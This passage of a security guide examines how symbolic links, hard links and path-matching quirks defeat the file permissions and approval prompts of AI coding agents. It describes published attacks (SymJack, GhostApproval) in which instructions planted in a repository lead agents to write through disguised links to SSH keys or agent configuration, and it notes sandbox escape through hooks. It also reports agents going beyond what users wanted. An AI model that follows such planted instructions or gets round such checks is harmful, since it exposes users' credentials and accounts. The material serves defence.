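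The problem was not limited to Claude Code. *Takedown* (2025) examined eight coding agents and found that all but one mishandled links to places outside the workspace. (One of the eight had no file tools of its own and read files through the terminal.) It also describes a third-party module that brings such links into an otherwise harmless project, along with file names that contain instructions for the model. The agent could then read or write files outside the workspace without any action by the user.

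In Commey's tests, a purely textual allowlist, which accepted only relative paths without `..` and did not resolve links, stopped 4 of 15 scripted attacks on the file system. The full broker stopped 10 and held the other 5 for a person to review. Because the full broker has many other defences, Commey also removed them one at a time. Removing the step that classifies a file by its resolved path allowed five attacks that the full broker had contained to succeed, including reads of `.env` through a link with a harmless name. Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence, so the counts are weak evidence of how often such attacks occur, but the comparison isolates what this step contributes.

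### Matching the requested path and the resolved path

According to Anthropic's documentation, when a path requested in Claude Code goes through a symbolic link, an allow rule applies only if it matches both the requested path and the resolved path. A deny rule applies if it matches either.

| Requested path matches | Resolved path matches | Allow rule | Deny rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Applies | Applies |
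| Yes | No | Does not apply | Applies |
| No | Yes | Does not apply | Applies |
| No | No | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Suppose Dana allows reads of everything under `/home/dana/shop` and denies everything under `/home/dana/.ssh`, and `docs/key` in the shop directory is a symbolic link to a file in `.ssh`. A request for `docs/key` matches the allow rule by its requested path but not by its resolved path, so the allow rule doesn't apply. The resolved path matches the deny rule, so Claude Code refuses. Without the deny rule, no rule would apply, and Claude Code's file tools would normally ask Dana by default.

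A request for `/home/dana/shop-backup/customers.csv` involves no link, so its requested and resolved paths are the same. If the program compares whole components, neither rule matches and the default again applies. A correct check must compare whole components to handle the sibling directory and resolve paths to handle the link, since neither step solves both problems.

For deny rules, it is important to check the requested path as well as the resolved one. Many developers keep secrets in one place and make `.env` a link to them, for example to `/home/dana/settings/shop-dev`. A rule for `**/.env` matches the requested path but not the resolved one. Commey's broker compares its rules only with the resolved path, so a `.env` that links to `config/local.txt` in the workspace would lose the protection of the `.env` rule.

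For allow rules, the extra condition is mostly a precaution, and it causes some unnecessary prompts. If Dana has a link `~/current` that leads to `~/shop`, a request for `~/current/cart.js` resolves to an allowed file, but the allow rule doesn't apply. Dana then gets a prompt for a file that the agent is already allowed to read as `~/shop/cart.js`.

Checking only the requested path and the final target can miss a link between them. Suppose `docs/settings.txt` links to `.env`, which links to `/home/dana/settings/shop-dev`. If an agent requests `docs/settings.txt`, a rule for `.env` matches neither the requested path nor the final one. Claude Code checks every link along the way when it applies rules for its `/cd` command, which moves a session to another directory. For its file tools, Anthropic describes checking only the two paths. Dana can close this gap by denying the directory that holds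 the secrets as well as the `.env` name.

Some paths can't be resolved, such as a link that leads back to itself. Claude Code's Read, Edit and Write tools refuse these paths, which is the right default when a check can't finish.

### The gap between check and use

Everything so far assumes that the file system does not change. A program that resolves a path, approves it and then opens it by name makes the kernel look the name up twice, and someone may change a link between the two lookups. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a study of agents that use web browsers, lists the common ways to exploit it: replacing the file with a symbolic link, renaming a directory in its path, or inserting a hard link.

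The classic research concerns Unix programs that run with an administrator's rights on behalf of an ordinary user. Such a program could call `access` to check whether that user may read a file, and then call `open`. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no sequence of such calls is safe if the program can check permission only by path, no single call both checks and opens the file, and the attacker can win every race. In their proof, the attacker puts a permitted file at the path just before each check and the forbidden file there just after it. Every check then passes and every `open` returns the same forbidden file, so the program cannot detect the swap by comparing results.

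The race was hard to win in practice. A carefully tuned attack by Dean and Hu succeeded 14 times in a million attempts on a 500 MHz computer running FreeBSD, and 1,316 times in a million on a workstation from the early 1990s. They suggested that faster processors ran more instructions before the system switched to another program, which gave an attacker less opportunity to interfere.

Dean and Hu therefore proposed making the attacker win many races in a row. Their method repeats the check and the opening *k* more times and confirms that each opening reaches the same file, so an attacker has to win 2*k* + 1 races. If the chance of winning each race is *p* and the races are independent, the chance of winning them all is about *p*²ᵏ⁺¹. For *k* = 7, which requires 15 wins, they estimated the attacker's chance at less than 10⁻¹⁵.

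A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) published a reply with the same main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, in which they beat this defence in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 of 100 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. An attacker who controls the directories can make each lookup so slow that the program has to wait for the disk, and can detect when each lookup begins, so the races are not independent events with fixed odds. Even with *k* raised to 100, the attacker still won 22 of 100 trials on Linux and all 100 on FreeBSD.

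Those computers are two decades old, but newer measurements are no more reassuring. In *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, Naeem and Henry (2026) studied a race in runc, a program that sets up containers (isolated environments with their own view of the file system). The typical gap between check and use lasted at most 28 millionths of a second, but an ordinary attack still succeeded in 603 of 2,000 runs.

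The race matters only when the agent program can open something that the attacker's code cannot. If Dana runs shell commands without a sandbox, a malicious script can read the SSH key directly. If the sandbox blocks `~/.ssh`, the script can't read the key but can still change links in the workspace. Claude Code's file tools work outside that sandbox, so the script might change a link just after a file tool has checked it.

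Commey found this weakness in the broker while building it. The broker refused a link in the last part of a path but not in the directories before it, so a script could leave a process running to replace a directory with a link. Commey then made the broker open the path one component at a time and barred the agent's scripts from starting further processes. The swap succeeded in all 10 trials with both defences removed, but never with either one in place.

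### Opening a file safely

Dean and Hu's proof also suggests a solution, because it no longer holds if a program can check the file it has already opened. When the kernel opens a file, it gives the program a file descriptor, a number that stands for that open file. Later changes to links or directory names don't change which file the descriptor refers to. The program can open the file first, query the kernel to identify the file behind the descriptor, and compare that file with its lists. If a rule forbids the file, the program closes it without passing any content to the model.

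When Claude Code's file tools open an approved file, they confirm that the path still resolves to the location the permission check approved. This fully closes the gap between the permission check and opening the file only if the tool examines the file it has opened, because looking up the path again would leave a new, shorter gap.

Opening a file before checking it works well for reading ordinary files but badly for writing, because opening can create a file or empty an existing one before any check. A contributor to Bugtraq, a security mailing list, made this objection in 1994, adding that the program can delete an unwanted new file afterwards, but the damage may already have happened.

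The other approach is to limit which links the kernel will follow while it opens the file. The option `O_NOFOLLOW` makes the open fail if the last component of the path is a link, but it doesn't affect links in the directories before it. Commey's early version had this weakness. The broker now opens the workspace directory, then uses `O_NOFOLLOW` to open each component relative to the one before it, so a link anywhere in the path causes a failure. For a read, it also checks that the file it opened has the same inode number as the file it approved.

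Since version 5.6, Linux can do this in a single call, `openat2`. The program supplies a descriptor for a starting directory, a path, and options that apply to every component of the path. The table covers three links in Dana's workspace, with `/home/dana/shop` as the starting directory. `docs/key` points to the SSH key, `docs/start.md` points to `guide.md` in the same directory, and `vendor` points to the directory `/home/dana/lib`.

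| Option | `docs/key` | `docs/start.md` | `vendor/config.js` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Opens the SSH key | Opens `guide.md` | Opens the outside file |
| `O_NOFOLLOW` | Refuses | Refuses | Opens the outside file |
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Refuses | Opens `guide.md` | Refuses |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

For a workspace allowlist, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` is usually the best choice. It permits links as long as every step stays below the starting directory. It rejects any link to an absolute path, even one that leads back into the workspace, so Dana may have to rewrite a few links as relative ones. According to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, the kernel also returns an error if something changes during the lookup and it can't be sure that a `..` stayed inside the starting directory. The program can then try again.

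`RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` is stricter and causes more trouble. The Linux man-pages advise programmers to make it configurable unless they need it for a specific security purpose, since people use links widely and a system update can introduce new ones. In a Node.js project, for example, the package manager normally fills `node_modules/.bin` with links to the project's tools, and a file tool that refused all links couldn't read any of them by those names. Zhong and colleagues include a report of a similar failure in Codex. Its Linux sandbox stopped working for a user whose `.codex` directory was a link to another disk partition, which broke the agent's editing tool.

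`openat2` replaces only the containment check. `.env` lies below the workspace directory, so `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` opens it like any other file. The program still has to compare the opened file with its deny rules before returning any content.

Few agent developers need to write this code from scratch. The agent OpenClaw, for example, handles sensitive file operations with a library that keeps reads and writes inside a chosen root directory. OpenClaw's *Secure file operations* describes the library as a guardrail for trusted code that receives untrusted path names and states that it is not a sandbox. The library's checks don't apply to a script that opens files without using it.

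### The same mistakes in container software

Container software routinely handles file systems prepared by strangers, so its developers have good reason to be careful with links. Their record suggests that even careful developers sometimes mishandle links.

In the runc race that Naeem and Henry measured, CVE-2021-30465, runc used a function designed for safe path handling to confirm that a destination was in the container before attaching a directory there. It then passed the path to the kernel's `mount` call, which looked the name up again. An attacker who swapped the directory for a link between the check and the mount could expose the host's files inside the container. In 2025, an NVIDIA container component turned out to have a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-23359, because it checked a library file and then mounted it by name.

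The fix to runc introduced another flaw, CVE-2023-27561. runc was supposed to confirm that a container's `/proc` was an ordinary directory, but it examined the resolved path. If a container image supplied `/proc` as a link to a directory, the check passed, and runc mounted the kernel's process information wherever the link led. The error was to ignore the requested path, which is the opposite of the error in Claude Code's early deny rules.

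`openat2` does not directly help in these cases because `mount` takes path names and has no equivalent options. Newer mounting system calls accept file descriptors instead.

Naeem and Henry also tested whether published fixes worked. In the time-keeping program chrony and the package manager rpm, a variant of the original attack still succeeded because the repaired code continued to look up some paths by name. Debian listed the rpm package in Debian 12 as fixed, although it contained the incomplete repair. Commey similarly found eight flaws in the broker, which was designed to prevent confusion between names and files. Seven of them involved that confusion.

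*Static Detection of Filesystem Vulnerabilities in Android Systems* (2024) gives one reason these flaws persist. The operating system cannot determine on its own whether following a link is a mistake, because that depends on what the programmer intended. Programmers can express their intent through safer calls such as `openat`, but they have to use them correctly every time.

### Names that resolution cannot connect

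Even a perfect resolution step leaves three kinds of alias.

The first is the hard link. If `~/shop/docs/old.txt` were a hard link to `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, its resolved path would be `/home/dana/shop/docs/old.txt`, and neither the both-paths rule nor `RESOLVE_BENEATH` would block access. Git stores symbolic links but not hard links, so an attacker can't plant one by getting Dana to clone a repository. But a script running under Dana's account could create one if the key and the workspace are on the same file system.

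The kernel records how many names a file has. Commey's broker asks for approval before it reads any file with more than one, because it can't determine the others. It also refuses to start a program while the workspace contains such a file. Commey added this second measure after discovering that a script could read `.env` through a hard link even though the broker guarded direct reads. Harmless files can trigger both measures. For example, Git may create hard links when someone clones a repository from a directory on the same machine. The search for hard links also takes longer as the project grows.

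A program can check more precisely for files it knows by name. It can compare the device and inode numbers of the file it has opened with those of `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, for example, and refuse access if they match. It should look up the protected file's numbers each time, because many editors save a file by replacing it, which gives it a new inode. This method doesn't work for a pattern such as `**/.env` unless the program first finds every file that matches.

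Bind mounts are the second kind. An agent is unlikely to create one, because doing so normally requires administrator rights, but development containers often use them to bring in directories from the host. If Dana's container attached the home directory at `/host`, a rule for `/home/dana/.ssh` would not match `/host/.ssh/id_ed25519`. Comparing inode numbers would catch this case too. The `openat2` option `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` prevents the lookup from crossing any mount point, including those the project legitimately uses. For a container, it is simpler to read the list of mounts and write the rules for the paths that exist inside the container.

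Letter case is the third kind. By default, macOS treats `.env` and `.ENV` as the same file. Its `realpath` returns the spelling stored on the disk, so resolution handles files that already exist, but a new file has no stored spelling. In Commey's broker, a request to create `.VSCODE/tasks.json` matched no rule, although the code editor VS Code would later open that file as `.vscode/tasks.json` and could run the tasks in it. The broker now ignores case when matching rules.

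Ignoring case when matching paths is safe for deny rules on any file system, since at worst they block a few extra files. It is safe for allow rules only where the file system also ignores case. On Dana's Linux machine, `~/shop` and `~/Shop` can be two different directories, and permission to read one should not extend to the other.

None of these methods can detect a copy. The key in `~/notes/deploy.txt` has its own path and inode, and nothing in the file system connects it to the file Dana copied it from.

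## Writes through links and what the approval prompt shows

When no rule settles a request, most coding agents ask the user, but a symbolic link can make the prompt describe the wrong file. Suppose `docs/key` is a symbolic link to Dana's private SSH key, and Dana's agent tries to edit `docs/key`. If the agent program builds its prompt from the requested path, Dana sees the name of a file in the shop's documentation. If Dana approves, the edit changes the SSH key.

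An attacker who controls a link can turn one approved edit into control of Dana's account. A new line in `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`, which lists the keys that may log in to the account, lets the holder of another key log in without a password. A new line in a shell's startup file runs the next time Dana opens a terminal. In 2026, two security companies demonstrated this kind of attack on products from a total of nine vendors.

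### SymJack

Rony Utevsky of Adversa AI published the first report, *SymJack* (2026), on 26 May. It describes a malicious repository with an instructions file, which coding agents read at startup and treat as guidance from the developer. In this file, the attacker tells the agent to make a routine copy of a media file, but the destination is a link to the agent's own configuration. If the user approves the copy, the copied file replaces the configuration, and the agent runs the attacker's program with the user's full privileges when it next starts.

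The copy used a shell command. The agents' own write tools warned about sensitive paths, but the approval prompt for a shell command showed only the command's text. The attack worked on all six command-line agents that Utevsky tested.

| Agent | What the prompt showed about the link | Vendor's response, according to Utevsky |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Nothing at first; later versions added warnings | Rejected the report as out of scope, but changed the prompt |
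| Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI | Nothing | Declined, because explicit approval is intended behaviour |
| Cursor Agent CLI | Nothing | Declined as a duplicate of an earlier report about links |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | A warning for links leading out of the project, without the real target | None by publication |
| Grok Build | Nothing | None by publication |
| Codex CLI | Nothing | Declined as theoretical, because the user approves the copy |

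In the Claude Code demonstration, the links pointed to configuration files inside the workspace. A check that flags only writes outside the workspace would miss writes through these links, and Copilot's warning did not appear for such links.

The attack may not need a person's approval. Many companies run agents on build servers that automatically trust the project and approve every tool call. Utevsky warns that one malicious pull request (a proposed change to the code) could expose every secret on such a server.

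### GhostApproval

On 8 July, the cloud security company Wiz, which Google owns, published similar findings about six assistants. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a repository with a link named `project_settings.json` and setup instructions that tell the agent to edit it. The link leads to a sensitive file in the user's home directory. All six assistants wrote through the link, but they differed in what they showed the user and when.

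| Assistant | What the user saw | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Claude Code | A question about editing `project_settings.json` | Report rejected, though newer versions warn |
| Augment | No prompt for reading or writing | Acknowledged, with no fix released |
| Cursor | A proposed change to the link's path | Fixed in version 3.0 |
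| Google Antigravity | A permission prompt with the link's path | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged, with no fix released |

Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity requested approval before writing but showed the wrong file. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file before their approval buttons appeared, and Augment showed no prompt. Correcting the prompt text would not have been enough for the last three tools.

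Augment also followed a link when reading. Wiz placed a file of fake Amazon credentials outside the workspace, linked to it from the project, and asked Augment about keys in the project. Augment read the file and showed its contents in the chat.

In several tests, the model had recognised the problem. Claude Code identified `project_settings.json` as a shell configuration file in its reasoning text, but the prompt still showed only the harmless name. The program that displays the prompt therefore needs its own check for links, even when the model is aware of them.

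AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) confirms that Amazon Q's language server, the component behind its editor plugins, failed to validate links that led outside the trusted workspace. AWS offers no workaround, so users need version 1.69.0 or later. The server normally updates itself, but a company network may block the update.

NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* describes a somewhat different fault in Cursor from the one Wiz saw. In Wiz's test the user clicked Accept, but the NVD entry describes a write with no approval. Cursor tried to resolve the path before writing, but if that failed, it wrote to the requested path anyway. A link whose target didn't exist was enough to cause the failure. This is much like the error-handling fault in Anthropic's Filesystem server. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

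### Whether the user consented

Anthropic closed Wiz's report the day after Wiz submitted it, replying that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model." It pointed out that the user had confirmed that they trusted the directory at the start of the session and then approved the edit. According to Utevsky, Google and OpenAI gave similar reasons for declining SymJack. Google described a user who clones a malicious repository and approves its command as attacking themselves.

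This argument has some merit. A hostile repository can do harm without a link if Dana trusts it and approves `npm test` without a sandbox. No prompt can make it safe to work in such a folder, and a vendor can reasonably expect users to be careful about which folders they trust.

Wiz and Utevsky reply that approval means little if the prompt misdescribes the action. Someone who agrees to edit `project_settings.json` has not agreed to change the list of keys that can log in to their account. Trust in `~/shop` also does not extend to `~/.ssh`, which lies outside it. And an old link that a colleague created for convenience can mislead even a user who judged the repository correctly.

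The dispute continued in November over Claude Code's extension for the editor VS Code. According to a Korean news report, *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), a researcher found that the approval prompt in version 2.1.322 still showed only the path inside the workspace when a linked directory led elsewhere. The command-line version already showed the real destination. Anthropic reportedly answered that the prompt was a sufficient safeguard and that the details in it were not part of the security control.

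The researcher asked why Claude Code prompts for such links if trusting a folder means trusting every link in it. They also pointed out that a folder can change after the user trusts it. If an attacker takes over a colleague's account and commits a link to a shared repository, the link arrives with the next update. In some permission modes, the agent can also rename a familiar link without asking, so the user may no longer recognise it.

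The researchers have the better argument about the prompt, because showing the real target takes no choice away from users, and they can't make an informed decision without it. Vendors also seem to agree with the researchers more than their replies suggest. AWS, Cursor and Google all treated GhostApproval as a vulnerability, and Google fixed Antigravity on 22 May despite declining the SymJack report about its command-line tools.

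Anthropic also improved Claude Code's prompts, but accounts of when are hard to reconcile. Anthropic told Wiz that a link warning for edits and writes had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report, but Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as the affected one. Utevsky found that version 2.1.128 still gave no warning for shell copies to the project's configuration files, and that 2.1.129 did.

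### What a prompt should show

Resolving the path before the permission check gives the agent program the real target, and any question to the user should include it. Utevsky recommends this for shell commands that write files as well as for file tools. For Dana's link, the prompt might read:

> Edit `/home/dana/.ssh/id_ed25519`?
> This file is outside `/home/dana/shop`. The agent requested it as `docs/key`.

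The prompt should show the real target first, since that is the file that will change, and then the requested name, which helps Dana find the link. The target also needs to appear in the prompt's question. In Utevsky's comparison of Claude Code versions, the version 2.1.129 prompt for a link to an SSH key mentioned `.ssh` only in the option to always allow access to that directory, so a user who chose a plain "Yes" could easily miss it.

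Wiz also recommends a clear warning when the target is outside the workspace. SymJack shows that this isn't enough, because a link can lead to a file inside the workspace that controls the agent. A prompt should identify those files too.

The program must then wait for an answer before writing. An Undo button can restore the old contents, but it can't reverse what happened in the meantime. If the write added an attacker's key to `authorized_keys`, the attacker may already have logged in.

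The editor Zed handles this case well. Brandt, in *agent*, added a separate prompt for links that lead outside the project. This prompt shows the resolved target and replaces the ordinary one, so the user answers only once. If a deny rule covers the request, Zed refuses without asking. The user can approve or deny only that one request, which is sensible because a lasting approval for a link's name could later apply to a different target.

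Waiting for a person to approve a write also lengthens the time between checking the path and using it, perhaps to several minutes, so the program must confirm after the person answers that the path still leads to the file shown in the prompt.

### What Claude Code does now

Claude Code's Edit and Write tools now refuse a path that is itself a symbolic link. According to Anthropic, they direct the model to the link's target. To make the change, the model has to request the real path, which Claude Code can then check against its rules and show to the user.

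A write can still go through a link if one of the directories in the path is a link or if a shell command does the writing. Claude Code then checks where the write would end up. If the requested path is inside the working directories but the resolved path is outside, the result depends on the permission mode:

- In `acceptEdits` mode, which normally approves edits in the workspace, Claude Code doesn't approve the write automatically.
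- In auto mode, in which a classifier (a separate model check) normally reviews risky actions in place of the user, Claude Code asks the user unless an allow rule approves the write. The prompt gives the resolved path.
- In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code skips permission prompts, so users shouldn't rely on it to catch these writes.

The exception in auto mode matters because the classifier has limited information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. A tool call that copies a file to `docs/settings.mp4` doesn't show that the destination is a link. In the original design, edits inside the project didn't go to the classifier at all.

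Anthropic's release notes list two recent changes that affect writes. Since 30 October 2026, the setting `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories` makes the editing tools refuse paths outside the working directories in every mode, but it doesn't cover shell commands. A check that depends on recognising a command can miss another spelling of it, such as `/bin/cp` for `cp`. On 9 November, Claude Code began to apply the same path checks to both.

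Dana can also look for links before starting an agent in a new repository. The command `find . -type l -ls` lists each link in the current directory and its subdirectories, and the link's target. It is best run before installing packages, since `node_modules` may add hundreds of harmless links. For the VS Code extension, the researcher recommends running `realpath` on the displayed path before approving a request, and refusing if the result is unexpectedly outside the workspace.

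### How carefully people read prompts

Even an accurate prompt only works if the user reads it. Anthropic's article on auto mode reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It doesn't give the number of users, the period or the kinds of request. Most requests are probably harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them, and the figure alone doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes.

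Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97% and describes an experiment that tests attention more directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

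The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the setting alone can't easily explain the decline during a session, which fits the common experience of clicking through repeated questions.

The danger in this experiment was visible in the prompt. If a prompt instead shows `project_settings.json` while the program writes to `authorized_keys`, even an attentive user cannot notice the problem. Showing the real target gives users a chance to catch it, but the experiment suggests that many would still approve the write, especially late in a long session.

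A classifier doesn't fully solve this either. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the auto mode classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It often detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may have stronger opinions about plans, but plans also appear less often and contain more to read. For file access, this favours asking less often. Dana has no reason to let the agent write to `~/.ssh`, so a rule should block those writes, and routine edits in the workspace can go ahead without a prompt. With fewer prompts to answer, Dana is more likely to notice an unexpected path in one of them.

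## Writing deny rules for credentials and control files

A deny rule should block writes to `~/.ssh` outright, so that nobody has to answer a prompt about them. Deny rules suit any file that the agent never has a good reason to open or change. Dana's read allowlist already contains little beyond the workspace and `~/.nvm`, so a deny list may seem redundant.

Dana's allowlist covers the workspace, so it also covers the `.env` file inside it. Dana could leave `.env` off the allowlist only by naming every other file in the project and updating the list whenever somebody added one. A deny rule blocks `.env` and leaves the other files readable.

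Deny rules also limit the damage when the allowlist is wrong. Dana might add the whole home directory so that the agent can compare two projects, or copy a configuration like makandra's, which restores access to the agent's own login. A rule against `~/.aws` still applies after either mistake. A rule against `~/.ssh` also blocks access through a link to that directory, whatever its name, if the program checks the resolved path. The University of Vermont recommends a deny rule for any path that Claude should never touch.

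### Where credentials usually lie

Dana has to write this list because Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in deny list for credentials. Even in auto mode, the classifier by default lets the agent read `.env` and send the credentials in it to the service they belong to, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*.

The table is a starting list for Linux, with macOS paths where they differ. The last column shows what may stop working inside a sandbox that enforces the entry.

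| Kind | Paths | What may stop working |
|---|---|---|
| SSH and signing keys | `~/.ssh`, `~/.gnupg` | Git over SSH, signed commits |
| Cloud accounts | `~/.aws`, `~/.azure`, `~/.config/gcloud` | The providers' command-line tools |
| Package registries | `~/.npmrc`, `~/.pypirc`, `~/.cargo/credentials.toml`, `~/.m2/settings.xml` | Private packages, publishing |
| Git hosting | `~/.git-credentials`, `~/.config/git/credentials`, `~/.netrc`, `~/.config/gh`, `~/.config/glab-cli` | Pushing over HTTPS, the GitHub and GitLab clients |
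| Kubernetes and containers | `~/.kube`, `~/.docker/config.json` | `kubectl`, private images |
| Project secrets | `.env*`, `*.pem`, `*.key` and `secrets/` in any project | Programs that load them |
| Shell and database history | `~/.bash_history`, `~/.zsh_history`, `~/.psql_history` | Almost nothing |
| Browser profiles | `~/.mozilla/firefox`, `~/.config/google-chrome`; on macOS, `~/Library/Application Support/Google/Chrome` | Almost nothing |
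| Password stores | `~/.password-store`, `~/.local/share/keyrings`; on macOS, `~/Library/Keychains` | Tools that fetch passwords |
| Agents' own files | `~/.claude/.credentials.json`, `~/.codex/auth.json`, the transcripts in `~/.claude/projects` | Almost nothing |

Some of these files hold secrets only by accident. Shell history contains a token if Dana once pasted it into a command. A transcript may contain any secret the agent read in an earlier session. Auto mode stops the agent from altering transcripts, but Anthropic notes that it doesn't stop the agent from reading them. Browser profiles hold session cookies, which can let somebody act as Dana on a website without the password.

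The table omits `~/.gitconfig` because Git needs it for Dana's name and settings. Similarly, Claude Code's setting for outside reads reopens the Git configuration to sandboxed commands but keeps `~/.git-credentials` blocked, according to Anthropic's *settings reference*. People who put an access token in the configuration itself, in a header that Git sends with each request, should add the file to `sandbox.filesystem.denyRead`. This list of paths that sandboxed commands may not read overrides the setting that reopens the file.

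The entry for `.env` is likely to cause trouble, because Dana's tests will fail in the sandbox if they load the database password from that file. The best fix is to give the tests a separate configuration file that contains the password of a throwaway database and has a name the deny rule doesn't match. Pushing to a server over SSH is easier to deal with, because Dana can do it by hand.

### Files that widen the agent's access

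Dana needs to stop the agent from reading credentials and from changing control files, which determine what the agent may do or make programs run automatically. The agent can usually read control files safely.

| Control file | What a change could do |
|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.json`, `.claude/settings.local.json`, `~/.claude/settings.json`, `~/.codex/config.toml` | Add a permission or weaken the sandbox |
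| `.claude/hooks`, `.mcp.json` | Start a program outside the sandbox |
| `~/.bashrc`, `~/.zshrc`, `~/.profile` | Run commands when Dana next opens a terminal |
| `.git/hooks`, `.git/config`, `~/.gitconfig`, `.husky`, `.pre-commit-config.yaml` | Run a program when Dana next uses Git |
| `.vscode`, `.idea`, `.devcontainer` | Run a program when Dana opens the project in an editor |
| `.npmrc` and `.yarnrc.yml` in the project | Change where packages come from |
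| `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` | Let somebody else log in |
| `~/.local/bin` and other directories of programs | Replace a command that Dana runs by name |

Hooks are commands that a program runs automatically at set points, such as before each tool call or commit. Claude Code runs its own hooks outside the sandbox with the user's full access. A sandboxed script that could add a hook would escape the sandbox when that hook ran.

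Claude Code already protects many of these files, but its permission system and its sandbox use separate lists. Anthropic says the sandbox blocks writes to Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, `.vscode`, `.idea`, and the hooks and configuration inside `.git`. The permission system's list also includes `.husky`, `.devcontainer` and `.pre-commit-config.yaml`, which Anthropic doesn't mention when describing the sandbox. A test script in Dana's sandbox may therefore be able to write a hook to `.husky`, which Git would run outside the sandbox at Dana's next commit. Dana can block such writes by adding these three paths to `sandbox.filesystem.denyWrite`.

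Repeating the built-in protected paths as deny rules is also useful. In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code lets the agent write to these paths without a prompt, but deny rules still apply.

Codex is stricter about Git than Claude Code, which lets the agent commit but not install a hook. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Profiles*, reports that Codex keeps `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only even inside a writable workspace. Committing requires writing to `.git`, so the agent can't commit without leaving the sandbox. OpenAI's example profile also makes `.devcontainer` read-only in a writable project.

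No list of control files can be complete, because ordinary source files also affect what runs. For example, `package.json` defines the command that `npm test` runs, and the agent may have good reason to change it. Dana still has to review changes to such files before running the project's code outside the sandbox.

### How a rule can miss its file

Suppose Dana wants to protect a directory named `secrets` in every project and adds the deny rule `Read(/secrets/**)` to `~/.claude/settings.json`. Claude Code accepts the rule without an error but applies it to `~/.claude/secrets`, which doesn't exist. The agent can still read project directories such as `~/shop/secrets`.

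In Claude Code's permission rules, a path with a single leading slash is relative to a directory that depends on which settings file contains the rule, not to the root of the file system. `/secrets/**` refers to `secrets` in the project directory if the rule is in the project's settings, and to `secrets` in `~/.claude` if it is in the user's settings. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* documentation described such paths as relative to the project root, so somebody who learned the syntax from it could easily expect a rule in the user's settings to apply to the project.

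The sandbox's lists use the ordinary convention. This table shows what the same text means in each of the two places if Dana writes it in the user settings file.

| Text of the entry | In a `Read` rule | In the sandbox's `denyRead` |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/dana/.ssh` | `~/.claude/home/dana/.ssh` | `/home/dana/.ssh` |
| `//home/dana/.ssh` | `/home/dana/.ssh` | `/home/dana/.ssh` |
| `~/.ssh` | `/home/dana/.ssh` | `/home/dana/.ssh` |
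| `.env` | Any `.env` in or below the current directory | `~/.claude/.env` |

Paths that begin with `~/` mean the same in both, so they are the best choice for anything in the home directory.

A deny rule can also miss files because of where they are. `Read(.env)` covers any file named `.env` in or below the current directory, but not above it. If Dana starts Claude Code in `~/shop/api`, the rule doesn't cover `~/shop/.env`. `Read(//**/.env)` covers `.env` files anywhere on the file system.

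A deny rule with a single directory name applies at any depth, so `Read(secrets/**)` covers every directory named `secrets` below the current one. A rule with a longer path, such as `Read(config/secrets/**)`, covers only `config/secrets` directly below the current directory and misses `packages/api/config/secrets`. The pattern `**/config/secrets/**` covers both. Allow rules are narrower for single names, so `Edit(src/**)` permits edits only in the top-level `src`. Anthropic's choice errs on the safe side for both kinds of rule, but a pattern may not cover the same files after it is moved from one list to the other.

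Codex has a numerical limit. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Filesystem Security*, explains that Codex may expand a pattern into a list of matching files before the sandbox starts, and that the setting `glob_scan_max_depth` limits how far down it looks. With a value of 3, `**/*.env` becomes four patterns:

- `*.env`
- `*/*.env`
- `*/*/*.env`
- `*/*/*/*.env`

A file at `services/billing/eu/test/.env` is four directories down, so none of them matches it. A higher value covers it but makes the sandbox slower to start.

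A careful deny list has both `*.env` and `.env*`, because the names of these files vary. The pattern `*.env` matches `.env` and `production.env`, but not `.env.production`. Adding `.env*` covers that file, along with `.env-old` and `.env~`, a backup copy that some text editors leave behind. The narrower pattern `.env.*` would miss those last two.

The broader pattern also blocks `.env.example`, a template that many projects include to show which settings they need. In Claude Code, an exclamation mark at the start of a pattern makes an exception, as in Git's ignore files. `Read(.env*)` followed by `Read(!.env.example)` blocks every matching file except the template. The exception must come after the rule it modifies. It can't unblock a file if a rule blocks the whole directory, and it has no effect on rules that start with `/`, `~/` or `//`.

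Several other entries look valid and do nothing, or less than they appear to:

- Claude Code accepts `Write(docs/**)` and `Glob(docs/**)` but never matches a file against them. The working forms are `Edit(docs/**)` and `Read(docs/**)`.
- In the sandbox's lists, `~/data/{keys,tokens}` refers to one directory with braces in its name. Covering `keys` and `tokens` takes two entries.
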